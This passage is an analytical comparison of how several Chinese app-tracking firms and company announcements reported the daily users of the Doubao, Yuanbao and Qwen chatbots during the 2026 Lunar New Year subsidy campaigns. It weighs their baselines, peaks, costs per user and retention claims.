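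The table covers only three apps. Reuters reported no AICPB figures for Ernie, although Baidu also ran a holiday campaign, or for DeepSeek, which had many millions of users but no comparable giveaway. Doubao "won" in the sense that it had the most daily users of the three, as it did before the campaigns began.

Doubao gained about 75 million daily users between early February and New Year's Eve, Yuanbao gained 30 million and Qwen gained just over 20 million. The combined gain of about 125 million counts some people more than once, because someone who collected cash from Yuanbao, ordered tea through Qwen and entered Doubao's draw on the same evening is counted as a daily user of all three apps.

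Dividing Morgan Stanley's estimates of what the campaigns cost by the gains in daily users gives about 20 yuan for each additional user of Doubao, 33 for Yuanbao and 250 for Qwen. Alibaba did very badly on this measure, but it kept paying for orders until early March, and its vouchers brought shops sales as well as getting Qwen onto people's phones. The comparison also counts someone who opened Doubao once during the Gala the same as someone who learned to order dinner through Qwen.

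### A threshold rather than a measured peak

"Over 100 million" is only a lower bound on Doubao's peak, which could have been 101 million or 120 million. Reuters gave peaks of 50 million for Yuanbao and 30 million for Qwen, which are probably rounded. AICPB may have had a more exact number for Doubao, as it did for DeepSeek a year earlier, when it gave figures to four digits.

The baseline of 25 million is even less certain, because it is a threshold divided by an approximate multiple. If "about four times" means anywhere from 3.5 to 4.5 times, a peak of exactly 100 million implies between 22 million and 29 million daily users in early February. A peak of 120 million would imply between 27 million and 34 million.

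The early February baseline also differed between the apps. It would reflect ordinary use of Qwen and Doubao, but Tencent was already paying people to open Yuanbao. Yuanbao had nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025, and 20 million on a single day would be a remarkably high share of that audience. The app may well have grown over the autumn, but some of the 20 million had probably already come for the cash. In that case, the 2.5-fold increase understates the whole campaign's effect on Yuanbao's daily use.

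Yuanbao and Doubao both peaked on 16 February, and Reuters reported that Qwen did too. Only Doubao had a partnership with the Gala. Reuters wrote that the show had "likely helped" Doubao, which is reasonable, but something else evidently lifted its rivals that day. People were at home with relatives and had time to spare, and all three companies were offering them something. Part of Doubao's increase would presumably have happened without the Gala. AICPB's method may also have overstated the use of every app on such an unusual day, which would produce the same pattern.

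ByteDance counted 1.9 billion interactions during the Gala, which is consistent with a very large audience. If 100 million people made all of them, the average was 19 each, which is a lot for one evening but quite possible if every tap in a prize draw counted. With only 25 million people, the average would have been 76.

### Why the implied baseline looks too low

Doubao's starting figure is harder to believe than its peak. QuestMobile estimated that the app had 155 million weekly users in early December 2025. Each of them must have opened it on at least one day that week, so the daily counts would have to add up to at least 155 million, or an average of at least about 22 million a day.

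A baseline of 25 million is barely above that minimum. Over a week it gives 175 million daily uses among 155 million people. That could happen if 135 million of them opened Doubao on one day and the other 20 million on two. This can't be accurate for China's most popular chatbot. For January 2025, AICPB reported about 17 million daily and 78.6 million monthly users, which suggests that the average monthly user opened the app on six or seven days, if the daily figure is typical of the month.

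There is no sign that Doubao lost users between December and early February, so either QuestMobile's weekly figure was much too high or AICPB's figure for early February was much too low. An insider figure supports the second explanation, since KrASIA reported in December that Doubao had already passed 100 million daily users.

If AICPB was undercounting Doubao, the effect on its other two claims depends on whether it missed the same share of users every day. If it counted only a quarter of them each day, the fourfold increase would be right, but the true peak would be around 400 million. That is very unlikely, because it is twice the level that the press reported in September 2026, after months of further growth. AICPB more probably missed a larger share of users on ordinary days than on New Year's Eve. In that case, the peak could be roughly right, but the fourfold increase would greatly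 exaggerate the holiday's effect.

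## What other trackers reported for the same weeks

QuestMobile published holiday estimates on 27 February, two days after AICPB. It put Doubao's peak at 144.5 million daily active users (DAU), while AICPB had reported only that the app passed 100 million. AICPB, QuestMobile and two other Chinese trackers, MoonFox and Diandian, all ranked Doubao first. They disagree about which app came second, when Qwen peaked and how large Doubao was before the holiday.

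### QuestMobile's estimates

Morgan Stanley based its review of the holiday contest on QuestMobile's data, and Wallstreetcn summarised the bank's report on 3 March. By this account, Doubao had about 84 million daily users on 10 February, three days before its campaign began, and 144.5 million on Lunar New Year's Eve. Yuanbao rose from 7 million in January to 40.5 million on New Year's Eve. Qwen peaked earlier, at 73.5 million on 7 February, the day after Alibaba launched its vouchers.

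An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) gives Doubao 78.7 million daily users on 7 February. It doesn't name a tracker for that figure, but it gives QuestMobile's 73.5 million for Qwen on the same day, so the Doubao figure is probably QuestMobile's too. If so, Qwen was about 5 million users behind Doubao that day. Qwen never came that close in AICPB's data, where it had at most 30 million.

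QuestMobile also estimated weekly users. Doubao had 253 million in the week of 16 to 22 February, compared with an average of 179 million earlier in the year. Qwen had 134 million, 165 million and 127 million in the three weeks from 2 February. Yuanbao's count rose throughout those weeks to 56 million. Qwen's weekly count peaked a week after its daily count, which is possible if people spread their visits over more days in the second week.

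The Gala accounted for only part of the 60.5 million daily users that Doubao gained. Between 10 and 16 February, ByteDance also started its prize draw and released a new version of Doubao's underlying model and Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model. Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026), a second article on the same Morgan Stanley report, reported that the increase happened in a single day, which is wrong if the 84 million figure is for 10 February, as the first article stated.

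Ruwitch also reported that Doubao exceeded 144 million daily users, without naming a source. The number almost certainly comes from QuestMobile, so it doesn't independently confirm QuestMobile's estimate.

### AICPB and QuestMobile side by side

The table compares QuestMobile's estimates with the AICPB figures that Pan and Goh reported:

| Daily users | AICPB | QuestMobile | AICPB relative to QuestMobile |
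|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, before its campaign | about 25 million (implied, early February) | 84 million (10 February) | 30% |
| Doubao, peak | over 100 million (16 February) | 144.5 million (16 February) | at least 69% |
| Qwen, before its campaign | under 10 million (early February) | 7.07 million or about 17 million (accounts differ) | unclear |
| Qwen, peak | 30 million (16 February) | 73.5 million (7 February) | 41% |
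| Yuanbao, starting level | 20 million (early February) | 7 million (January) | 286% |
| Yuanbao, peak | 50 million (16 February) | 40.5 million (16 February) | 123% |

The gap between AICPB's figures and QuestMobile's varies by app, so no single multiplier would make the two agree. Multiplying AICPB's figures by 2.45 would raise Qwen's peak to QuestMobile's 73.5 million, but it would also raise Yuanbao's to more than 120 million, three times QuestMobile's estimate. Reducing AICPB's figures by a fifth to match QuestMobile's peak for Yuanbao would lower Qwen's to 24 million, even further from QuestMobile's number.

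Using a different multiplier for each app would not reconcile the two trackers' figures either. They report different growth rates, and multiplying an app's starting level and peak by the same number leaves its growth rate unchanged. Doubao's daily use quadrupled in AICPB's data but rose by 72% in QuestMobile's. Yuanbao's grew 2.5-fold in AICPB's data and nearly sixfold in QuestMobile's.

The dates could explain much of the difference for Yuanbao. QuestMobile's starting level is from January, before Tencent began giving away cash, and AICPB's is from early February, when the giveaway had probably started. Dates can't explain the difference for Doubao, because the app would have had to triple its users within a week, from 25 million in early February to 78.7 million on 7 February, before ByteDance had announced its promotion.

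QuestMobile's category of AI-native apps excludes AI plugins, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026). This narrower definition should give a lower number for Doubao than AICPB's, but QuestMobile's number is higher, so the definition doesn't explain the difference either.

The trackers' figures are closer for the number of daily users Doubao and Yuanbao gained. Doubao gained about 75 million in AICPB's data and 60.5 million in QuestMobile's, and Yuanbao gained 30 million and 33.5 million respectively. AICPB may have missed a fairly constant group of 45 to 60 million regular Doubao users each day but counted most of the newcomers. This is a guess, and the same explanation doesn't fit Qwen, which gained just over 20 million daily users in AICPB's data and at least 56.5 million in QuestMobile's.

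How well Alibaba appears to have spent its money depends heavily on the tracker. By AICPB's figures, it paid roughly eight to twelve times as much per additional daily user as its rivals. With QuestMobile's figures, Morgan Stanley's cost estimates come to about 25 yuan per additional daily user for Doubao, 30 for Yuanbao and 75 to 90 for Alibaba's Qwen, depending on Qwen's baseline. On that basis, Alibaba still paid the most, but only about three times as much as its rivals.

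### Checking the baselines against weekly users

AICPB's data implies a baseline of 25 million daily users for Doubao, which would amount to at most 175 million weekly users, even if nobody used it on more than one day a week. That is barely compatible with QuestMobile's estimate, reported by Caixin, of 155 million weekly users in December 2025, and incompatible with QuestMobile's average of 179 million for early 2026.

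Rounding could remove the outright contradiction, since AICPB's figures also allow a baseline of 29 million daily users, or 203 million over a week, counting each user once per day. But the average weekly user would then open Doubao on only 1.1 days a week, which is hard to believe of the country's most popular chatbot. QuestMobile's figure of 84 million daily users works out to 3.3 days a week.

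This check uses QuestMobile's figures on both sides, so it shows that the trackers contradict each other but doesn't show that QuestMobile is right. The insider figure KrASIA reported for December is also much closer to QuestMobile's baseline than to AICPB's.

AICPB's starting level for Yuanbao looks too high. QuestMobile estimated that the app had 20.8 million weekly users in December. If that was still roughly true when AICPB counted 20 million daily users, the average weekly user must have opened Yuanbao 6.7 days a week. QuestMobile's January estimate of 7 million daily users would imply about 2.4 days a week.

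But Yuanbao's audience was probably much larger by early February than in December. Diandian Data's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026) reported that Yuanbao topped the App Store's free chart as soon as its giveaway opened on 1 February and stayed there for five days. ("Tofu buns" in the title is a machine translation of "Doubao".) AICPB's 20 million could therefore be accurate for those days, if it includes people who came for the cash.

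AICPB may have reported a higher peak for Yuanbao because it included some people who used Yuanbao inside WeChat, where Tencent also promotes it. Including them would not affect its counts for Doubao or Qwen. However, AICPB's daily counts in early 2025 covered only mobile apps, so it would have had to change its method since then.

### When Qwen peaked

QuestMobile put Qwen's peak on 7 February, and AICPB put it on 16 February. Their user figures can't both be right, even though one set is weekly and the other daily. AICPB had Qwen at under 10 million daily users in early February and at no more than 30 million afterwards. For the week of 2 to 8 February, AICPB's daily figures therefore add up to at most 40 million for the four days before Alibaba launched the vouchers and 90 million for the three days after. Even if nobody used Qwen on more than one day, that total of 130 million is less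 than QuestMobile's 134 million weekly users. The true gap must be wider, because Qwen can't have been at AICPB's maximum on all three days if it peaked on 16 February.

Other data fit an early peak better. Diandian Data's *The AI search index has reached a new high* (2026) found that Qwen led the App Store chart for eight days from 6 February, until a health assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group overtook it on 14 February. Wallstreetcn reported that people placed about 120 million orders through Qwen between 6 and 12 February, or 17 million a day, and about 80 million more by 23 February, or around 7 million a day.

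Orders and downloads don't measure daily users. People who had installed Qwen for the milk tea could have opened it again on New Year's Eve to write a greeting or show it to a relative, without ordering anything. A second peak that evening is quite possible, but it would exceed the first only if many people did this.

The order figures also partly support the size of QuestMobile's estimate. QuestMobile estimated that about 14.8 million people took part in Qwen's promotion on 6 February and 19.7 million on 7 February, which is close to the average of 17 million orders a day. One person could place several orders, so the match may be partly luck. QuestMobile may also have adjusted its model to fit Alibaba's announcements.

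QuestMobile's estimate for 7 February implies that about 54 million people opened Qwen without taking part in the promotion, several times the app's usual audience. Many of them had presumably come for the vouchers and given up, since the rush of orders had overwhelmed Qwen's systems. If AICPB's method misses very short visits, it would have counted only the participants and the regular users. On QuestMobile's numbers, those two groups total about 27 million, close to AICPB's peak of 30 million. This could explain why AICPB's figure is so low, but not why its peak is so late, and there is no direct evidence that AICPB excludes short visits.

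### Who came second

MoonFox, like AICPB, put Yuanbao second, whereas QuestMobile put Qwen second. Nikkei Asia reported that in MoonFox's data, Doubao led and Yuanbao followed closely, while Qwen overtook DeepSeek. The four apps together had more than 70% of China's chatbot market. MoonFox gets its data from Aurora's code inside other companies' apps, so its ranking could be valuable independent evidence. But Nikkei Asia gave no user numbers from MoonFox and did not say whether the ranking was based on daily users, monthly users or something else. "Followed closely" is also hard to reconcile with AICPB's figures, in which Yuanbao had at most half as many users as Doubao.

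Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different days. QuestMobile's peaks for Qwen and Yuanbao are nine days apart, and Qwen had probably lost many of its daily users by New Year's Eve, 16 February. If each of Qwen's 127 million users that week opened it on two days, it averaged about 36 million a day, slightly fewer than Yuanbao had on New Year's Eve. QuestMobile's data could therefore put Yuanbao second that day, as AICPB's do, even though Qwen had the higher peak.

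Over longer periods, Qwen was clearly ahead of Yuanbao. It had more than twice as many users in the week of 16 to 22 February, according to QuestMobile. Monthly figures from another tracker, Xsignal, show a similar difference. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a Beijing News article, reported that Qwen grew from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February. Yuanbao had 79 million in June, nearly 40% below its February high, which implies a high of about 130 million.

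Xsignal's totals are larger than QuestMobile's, so the two firms' numbers should not be mixed. Xsignal counted 528 million monthly users of Doubao in June. TechNode gave QuestMobile's figure as 382 million for May, rising by 13.78 million in June. Xsignal's June total is about a third higher, perhaps partly because it includes people who used the website.

Ranking the apps by time spent instead of users could also change their order. QuestMobile estimated that in the week of New Year's Eve, users spent an average of 7 minutes a day in Yuanbao and 3 minutes in Qwen. People would therefore have spent more total time in Yuanbao than in Qwen unless Qwen had at least 2.3 times as many daily users. Doubao was also first in average time, at 8.7 minutes.

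### What Diandian measures

Diandian mainly provides app-store data, such as chart positions, downloads and searches. It reported that Doubao's downloads overtook those of Yuanbao and Qwen after New Year's Eve and stayed ahead. Across all platforms, Qwen's downloads overtook Yuanbao's during the holiday. Downloads are a poor measure of daily use for an app as established as Doubao, because millions of people already had it installed and could open it during the Gala without downloading anything.

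Diandian Data also estimated that Doubao reached 100 million daily users in China on New Year's Eve, the closest match to AICPB's claim from another tracker. But it published the estimate on 5 March, when AICPB's figure had been in the news for more than a week. It attributed the estimate to its own statistics but gave no more exact number. Reaching 100 million is also compatible with QuestMobile's peak of 144.5 million, so Diandian's estimate doesn't help decide whether AICPB's or QuestMobile's peak is more accurate.

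Some of Diandian Data's figures are hard to interpret. It reported that Qwen's App Store downloads rose by 36% from January to February and its "user activity" by 59%, while Xsignal's monthly count for Qwen more than quadrupled. A difference between iPhone and Android users could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since Qwen spent eight days at the top of Apple's chart. Diandian may have been reporting a change in an index rather than in the number of people. It also publishes a combined index for AI apps, in which Qwen rose by only 8% in February and Baidu's search app ranked above Doubao.

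The gap between AICPB and QuestMobile could come from the ages of the people they sampled, which Diandian's age data can be used to test. People aged 31 to 40 made up 48.6% of Yuanbao's users, while Qwen attracted many people aged 24 to 30 and Doubao had an unusually large share of users over 50. A tracker that sampled too many people in their thirties would overstate Yuanbao's use relative to the other two, as AICPB appears to have done.

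But age probably explains only a small part of the difference. AICPB's peak is 23% higher than QuestMobile's estimate for Yuanbao and 59% lower for Qwen, so the ratio of Yuanbao's figure to Qwen's is three times as high in AICPB's data. Even a sample consisting entirely of people aged 31 to 40 would produce a gap that large only if that age group made up no more than about 16% of Qwen's users. A real sample would be much less skewed.

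### Two baselines for Qwen

Accounts of QuestMobile's data also differ. Some put Qwen's daily users before the campaign at 7.07 million and the rise to the peak at 940%. Both Wallstreetcn articles put the starting level at about 17 million. Growth from 7.07 million to the peak of 73.5 million is 940%, while growth from 17 million would be about 330%.

Most likely, someone mistook a weekly figure for a daily one. The first Wallstreetcn article also gives 17 million as Qwen's average number of weekly users since the start of the year. That average must exclude the campaign, because three weeks with more than 120 million users each would have pushed it above 50 million. Qwen could have had 17 million users both daily and weekly only if all of them opened it every day. With 7.07 million daily users, the average weekly user opened Qwen on 2.9 days a week, close to the 3.3 days for Doubao.

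The two numbers could both be right if they come from different dates, with 7.07 million a typical level in January and 17 million the level on the day before the vouchers. But Qwen's daily use would then have more than doubled before the campaign began, and AICPB still had it at under 10 million in early February. AICPB's figure favours the lower baseline, but it is weak evidence because AICPB's other numbers differ so much from QuestMobile's.

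Another possibility is that someone mistyped 7 million as 17 million. The match with the weekly average would then be a coincidence. The typo would also have to have been made before Qwen's gain was calculated, because Wallstreetcn's figure of 56.5 million is 73.5 million minus 17 million.

Whether Qwen or Doubao gained more daily users depends on which baseline for Qwen is correct. If Qwen started at 17 million, it gained 56.5 million, slightly less than the 60.5 million Doubao gained with the help of the Gala. If it started at 7.07 million, it gained 66.4 million, more than Doubao.

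## What the companies and their insiders said

On 24 December 2025, nearly eight weeks before the Spring Festival Gala, the Chinese technology news site 36Kr reported that Doubao already had more than 100 million daily active users (DAU). Its sources were people inside ByteDance. If they were right, Doubao passed the milestone before any of the holiday campaigns began, and the roughly 25 million DAU that AICPB's data imply for early February is far too low.

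### The December milestone

At least two English-language outlets, TechNode and KrASIA, published versions of 36Kr's report, so their articles together count as one piece of evidence. TechNode attributed the number to people familiar with ByteDance's internal data. KrASIA's adapted translation said Doubao had "officially" passed 100 million, which suggests a company announcement, but it cited only multiple sources who had confirmed the milestone and no company statement.

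The insiders who spoke to 36Kr may have had reasons to exaggerate, and some of what they said was flattering. They said that ByteDance had spent less on marketing Doubao than on any of its other products that reached 100 million daily users, and that users were staying. But some also warned that ByteDance had no clear way to make money from the app and that serving so many people was expensive, details that a planted story would probably have left out.

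AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026), a profile of ByteDance dated 14 February, two days before the Gala, also puts Doubao's daily users at more than 100 million. AFP named no source for the number and may have taken it from the December reports. The profile also quotes a Doubao employee who had told LatePost, a Chinese technology outlet, that the app's real challenge would come only after it had passed 100 million. So at least one person at ByteDance was talking about the milestone as reached, or nearly reached, before the Gala.

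### Could both figures be right?

Doubao could have passed 100 million daily users in December and again on 16 February. The conflict is over the weeks in between, when AICPB's data imply that the app had only a quarter of that number.

The insiders may have been counting more kinds of use than AICPB does. ByteDance can count everyone who uses Doubao in the phone app, in a browser, on a computer or inside its other products, whereas AICPB's daily counts in early 2025 covered only mobile apps. But the website is too small to explain the gap of about 75 million daily users. toolswithai's *China AI Products Web Traffic TOP 20* (2026) puts the website's traffic at 112 million visits in January, or 3.6 million a day. Even if the true traffic were five times as high and every visit came from a different person, the website would account for less than a quarter of the gap.

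It is harder to rule out that the insiders' number included people using Doubao inside other ByteDance products, such as Douyin, because nobody has published a figure for that use. QuestMobile's count of 84 million on 10 February leaves out AI functions inside other apps. If that count is about right, including them could explain why the insiders' number was higher than QuestMobile's, but not why AICPB's was so much lower.

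The December figure might also have been a record for a single day. Neither English version gives a date for it or calls it an average, and companies tend to celebrate a threshold the first time they cross it. KrASIA mentioned a photo-collage feature that brought in millions of downloads a day. A craze like that could have lifted Doubao from an ordinary level of 80 or 85 million to 100 million. It is very unlikely to have done so from 25 million, because that would have required about as many extra users as AICPB's data show for the Gala night, which had a prize draw and red packets.

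A loss of users between December and February could explain AICPB's lower figure only if Doubao had lost three quarters of its users in about six weeks and then regained as many in two. QuestMobile's weekly estimates rose over the same period. Doubao could have fallen from 100 million to QuestMobile's 84 million, especially if the 100 million came from an unusually busy day, but that would explain little of the gap with AICPB.

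The remaining explanation, that AICPB undercounted, fits the evidence best because it agrees with both the insiders and QuestMobile. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if QuestMobile had adjusted its model to figures leaked from ByteDance, and outsiders can't rule that out. But even if the insiders had rounded 80 million up to 100 million, AICPB's baseline would still have missed more than two thirds of Doubao's users.

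AICPB may also never have put Doubao as low as 25 million. That baseline is only inferred from the "about four times" that Pan and Goh reported. AICPB's multiple may have referred to something else, such as new users or downloads, or someone may have copied it wrongly. Other news sites had garbled AICPB's daily figures for DeepSeek a year earlier, so such a mistake would not be surprising. The fourfold growth would be wrong either way.

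### What the companies announced for the holiday

The companies published plenty of holiday statistics, but only Tencent included a count of daily users.

| Company (app) | Date of announcement | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 17 February | 1.9 billion interactions | actions |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 17 February | over 100 million greetings, over 50 million images | things people made |
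| Tencent (Yuanbao) | 17 February | over 3.6 billion prize draws | actions |
| Tencent (Yuanbao) | 18 February | over 50 million DAU, 114 million monthly users | users |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 17 February | over 130 million first-time AI shoppers | people, over the whole campaign |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | week of 23 February | nearly 200 million orders | orders |

Publications described ByteDance's figure of 1.9 billion in different ways. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* gave it as the number of interactions during the broadcast, which lasted almost five hours. Nikkei Asia gave it as the total for the whole of New Year's Eve, which would include ordinary questions people asked Doubao that morning. Reuters called the interactions "AI-related queries", a narrower term that seems to exclude taps in a prize draw. None of these versions shows how many people took part. The count of 100 million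 greetings, which happens to match the DAU claim, doesn't show this either, because 20 million people could have written five each.

ByteDance also said, according to Caixin, that its models processed 63.3 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, in the busiest minute of the Gala. In December they were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 billion a minute on average. If both numbers cover the same models, the peak was less than twice the December average. The increase may seem small because the totals would also include use by businesses that pay for ByteDance's models. This makes token counts even less useful than interactions for estimating an audience.

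Tencent's announcement is the most useful of the three. It came a day after Tencent reported the 3.6 billion draws, according to KrASIA's *Yuanbao exceeds 50 million DAUs*. That is about 32 draws for each of Yuanbao's 114 million monthly users. The 50 million is a threshold that Yuanbao had passed on at least one day. Neither KrASIA nor Nikkei Asia explained whether Tencent counted only the separate app or also people who used Yuanbao inside WeChat. If Tencent counted only the app and Yuanbao passed 50 million on New Year's Eve, QuestMobile's estimate of 40.5 million for that day was at least 19% too low.

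Alibaba concentrated on shopping. Wang wrote in *Qwen App’s CNY campaign attracts over 120 million orders*, an article for Alibaba's news site, that people had placed the 120 million orders in the six days from 6 to 11 February, or 20 million a day. The dates in Wallstreetcn's account imply slightly fewer, 17 million a day. Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over bought something online for the first time. Wang gave no daily user count, and Ruwitch confirmed at the end of March that Alibaba had not disclosed one.

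The count of 130 million shoppers in KrASIA's *Qwen sees 130 million AI shoppers* covers everyone who tried AI shopping at any time during the campaign, so it isn't a daily audience. eHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026) cites the order count as evidence that roughly one in ten people in China had tried the service. Orders alone can't show that, since some people placed several, but 130 million shoppers would be a little over 9% of the population.

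These figures fit QuestMobile's count of Qwen's users better than AICPB's, but they don't settle which tracker was right. AICPB never put the app above 30 million daily users, so an average of 20 million orders a day would mean that at least two thirds of its users were buying something, if each buyer placed one order a day. That is a high share, given how many people ran into errors when the system crashed. With QuestMobile's peak of 73.5 million users, the share could be as low as about 27%.

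But Wang also wrote that Qwen had passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch on 17 November, well before the vouchers. QuestMobile's average of about 17 million weekly users for early 2026 is too low for that, since it would add up to only about 73 million over 30 days even if nobody came back for a second week. Alibaba may have counted people who used Qwen on its website or on a computer, or QuestMobile may have missed some users of the app. AICPB's figure of under 10 million daily users is compatible with 100 million a month if the average user opened Qwen on no more than three days that month.

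### Where AICPB's figures match the announcements

Two of the numbers Reuters attributed to AICPB match numbers the companies had announced. AICPB put Yuanbao's peak at 50 million, a week after Tencent said the app had passed 50 million. It also reported nearly 200 million Qwen orders, in the same week that Alibaba announced that figure.

AICPB almost certainly took the order count from Alibaba. Most tracking methods can detect that someone opened an app but not what they bought in it. Some panels may record more, since QuestMobile estimated how many people took part in Qwen's promotion, but a separate estimate of all orders would be unlikely to come so close to Alibaba's total. Alibaba had also released detailed order data on 23 February, two days before AICPB published, including 55 million cups of milk tea and 11.38 million cups of coffee. AICPB may well have credited Alibaba for the total,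 with the credit dropped before the figure reached Reuters.

The match for Yuanbao is more ambiguous. AICPB says it measures daily users, so it could have arrived at the 50 million figure by its own method. Tencent's announcement would then be good evidence that the method works, at least for Yuanbao on a busy day. If AICPB used Tencent's number instead, the match is no evidence of that. AICPB could also have measured Yuanbao itself and then adjusted the result to fit the announcement, which would make the match weaker evidence.

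The match is more surprising if AICPB rounds finely. Suppose an independent estimate of Yuanbao's peak was equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 million. If AICPB rounds to the nearest 10 million, it would publish 50 million by chance half the time. If it rounds to the nearest million, it would do so only about one time in 20, and copying would become the better explanation. Tencent's wording is also slight evidence of copying. Tencent chose "over 50 million" as a threshold for a press release, and the real peak could have been 52 or 55 million, so an independent estimate would not be especially likely to come out at exactly 50 million.

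An archived copy of AICPB's daily data from before 18 February could settle the question. If it already showed Yuanbao approaching 50 million, AICPB can't have copied the number. An unrounded peak would help too, as would a note from AICPB on which figures come from companies. The best test would be a case where AICPB published an estimate before the company disclosed its own number.

Doubao's 100 million is different because ByteDance announced no user count in February for AICPB to copy. AICPB could have known about the insiders' 100 million, which had been public since December, but if it had adjusted its data to fit that figure, it would also have put Doubao's early-February level near 100 million. That early-February baseline is therefore probably AICPB's own work. It is also the AICPB figure that conflicts most with other evidence, which is a poor sign for the method, wherever the 50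 million came from.

### From 100 million to 200 million

On 23 June, iFeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cited LatePost for the claim that more than 200 million people used Doubao every day, twice the figure claimed for February. In September, TechNode put daily users at the same level in a story about ByteDance halving a team of roughly 50 people who worked on its chat product. That story also came from LatePost, so the two reports aren't independent.

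The context in June makes the figure of more than 200 million daily users somewhat more believable. LatePost's point was that an app with that many users was earning less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on online sales. That is under half a fen per user, or less than a tenth of a US cent, and ByteDance would have had little reason to plant such a story. The figure also fits QuestMobile's estimate of 382 million monthly users for the first half of the year, since it would mean about half of them opened Doubao on a given day.

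The figure of 200 million daily users in late June also fits the December report of 100 million, as it would mean Doubao doubled in six months. Starting from AICPB's 25 million, Doubao would have had to grow eightfold in less than five months. DeepSeek grew faster than that in early 2025, but it was new and suddenly famous, whereas Doubao had been open to the public since August 2023.

The June article also reported an official figure from Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, who said that use of the Doubao models had reached 180 trillion tokens a day. That is 3.6 times the level reported in December, while daily users apparently only doubled. People may have been making longer requests, or businesses may have accounted for most of the growth.

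In November, ByteDance published a daily-user figure for a different product, Doubao Work. This office assistant, which works closely with ByteDance's workplace app Lark, launched on 25 August, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. 吕 (2026) reported in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* that ByteDance announced on 18 November that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers. The 8 million can't be added to the chatbot's 200 million, because many office workers presumably use both. It also doesn't show that the chatbot lost users.

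### What companies choose to publish

Company figures come from server records, so they avoid a tracker's sampling errors. Tencent and Alibaba are also publicly listed, so a false number could get them into trouble with regulators. It is therefore reasonable to believe Tencent's announcement that Yuanbao has passed 50 million daily users, at least on one day and under some definition of a daily user.

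The problem is that companies choose the day and the measure that suit them. They announce records, so their figures are nearly always high points, and a reader who collects them will see only growth. Judging by LatePost's figure, Doubao Work's revenue was already at least five times what the chatbot was earning in June, which may be why ByteDance was keen to advertise it. Alibaba counted orders because it wanted people to shop through Qwen.

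Nobody can rank the three chatbots using the February announcements, because each company reported a different measure. Doubao had 1.9 billion interactions, Yuanbao 50 million daily users and Qwen 130 million shoppers. The press needed a single measure for all three, and only outside trackers offered one.

The companies' silence is weak evidence about whose estimates were right. Alibaba published no user count for Qwen on 7 February, though QuestMobile's estimate of 73.5 million was well above Tencent's 50 million. That might suggest that AICPB's lower figure was nearer the truth, but Alibaba also had a reason to withhold a high number. It knew that the vouchers had caused the rush and that anyone could later compare a published peak with an ordinary day. ByteDance published no user count for New Year's Eve either, even though every tracker had Doubao in first place.

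## Whether the holiday users stayed

AICPB ranked Qwen first for retention and found that Yuanbao's use fell the most. In the comments that Pan and Goh quoted, AICPB said that Doubao and Yuanbao both faced "user retention challenges after the holiday peak". It credited Qwen's better result to "practical, everyday use cases". The only number given in support was Qwen's 22 million daily users on 21 February, 73% of its peak five days earlier.

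### What two daily totals can show

To measure retention, a company counts how many of the people who first opened an app on a given day open it again a week or a month later. Two daily totals aren't enough to calculate this. Suppose ten people open an app on Monday and seven open it on Saturday. If all seven were in Monday's group, retention is 70%. If only three were and the other four are newcomers, it is 30%. Qwen's 22 million presumably included some people who ordered their first free milk tea that day.

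Comparing a later total with the peak also makes apps that were already popular look better at keeping new users. By QuestMobile's figures, if every user gained over the holiday had left, Doubao would have kept 58% of its peak total and Yuanbao only 17%.

A fairer measure is how much of its gain an app kept. If Qwen started at just under 10 million users, it kept about 12 million of the 20 million it had gained, or 60%. Readers can't make the same calculation for Doubao and Yuanbao without their figures for 21 February.

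Five days is also a very short test, and all five fell within the public holiday. Alibaba was still handing out vouchers on 21 February, while ByteDance's promotion had ended on the 16th, so AICPB was comparing an app that still offered users rewards with one that had stopped. Tencent's giveaway officially ran until 23 February, but Reuters said it had wound down before Yuanbao's steepest losses.

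### Morgan Stanley's ranking

Morgan Stanley, using QuestMobile's data, ranked Qwen first for retention, Doubao second and Yuanbao third. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank found that Qwen's daily use stayed well above its earlier level. Doubao's fell noticeably but settled above where it had started, and Yuanbao's fell almost to its earlier level.

AICPB and QuestMobile disagree about how many people used Qwen and when it peaked, so their agreement that it held up best is some evidence that it did. But Alibaba extended its vouchers from 23 to 28 February and then to 3 March, the day Wallstreetcn published its summary, so Morgan Stanley can't have seen in either dataset how Qwen did without them. The bank warned that the extensions might explain part of the result.

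At the end of March, Shi and Guo (2026), in *Monthly App Tracker*, a report from the Japanese bank Nomura, published QuestMobile's daily user figures for January and February. They must be monthly averages, since the February figures are far below the peaks:

| App | January DAU | February DAU | Peak DAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 million | 95.8 million | 144.5 million |
| Qwen | 5.7 million | 38 million | 73.5 million |
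| Yuanbao | 7 million | 17.2 million | 40.5 million |

These averages support Morgan Stanley's interpretation of Doubao's figures. Suppose the app had about 80 million daily users until 12 February, in line with QuestMobile's figures for the 7th and 10th. Even if each of the next three days had matched the peak, Doubao would have had to average about 95 million from 17 to 28 February to reach 95.8 million for the month. It therefore kept at least 11 million more daily users than it had before its campaign, at least until the end of February.

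Yuanbao's average is consistent with a collapse in daily users after New Year's Eve. If the number fell straight back to 7 million, it must have averaged about 24 million in the first half of the month, which is plausible for an app that was giving away cash.

For Qwen, the January figure of 5.7 million makes the lower of the two reported baselines, 7.07 million, much more likely than 17 million. A summary of QuestMobile's data on the Chinese portal Sina mentions around 40 million daily users after the campaigns but doesn't make clear which app had them. It was most likely Qwen, because Doubao was far above that level and Yuanbao far below it. If the number describes the days after the campaigns, Qwen kept a little over half of its peak, but the number could instead be Qwen's average for February.

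### Shorter visits

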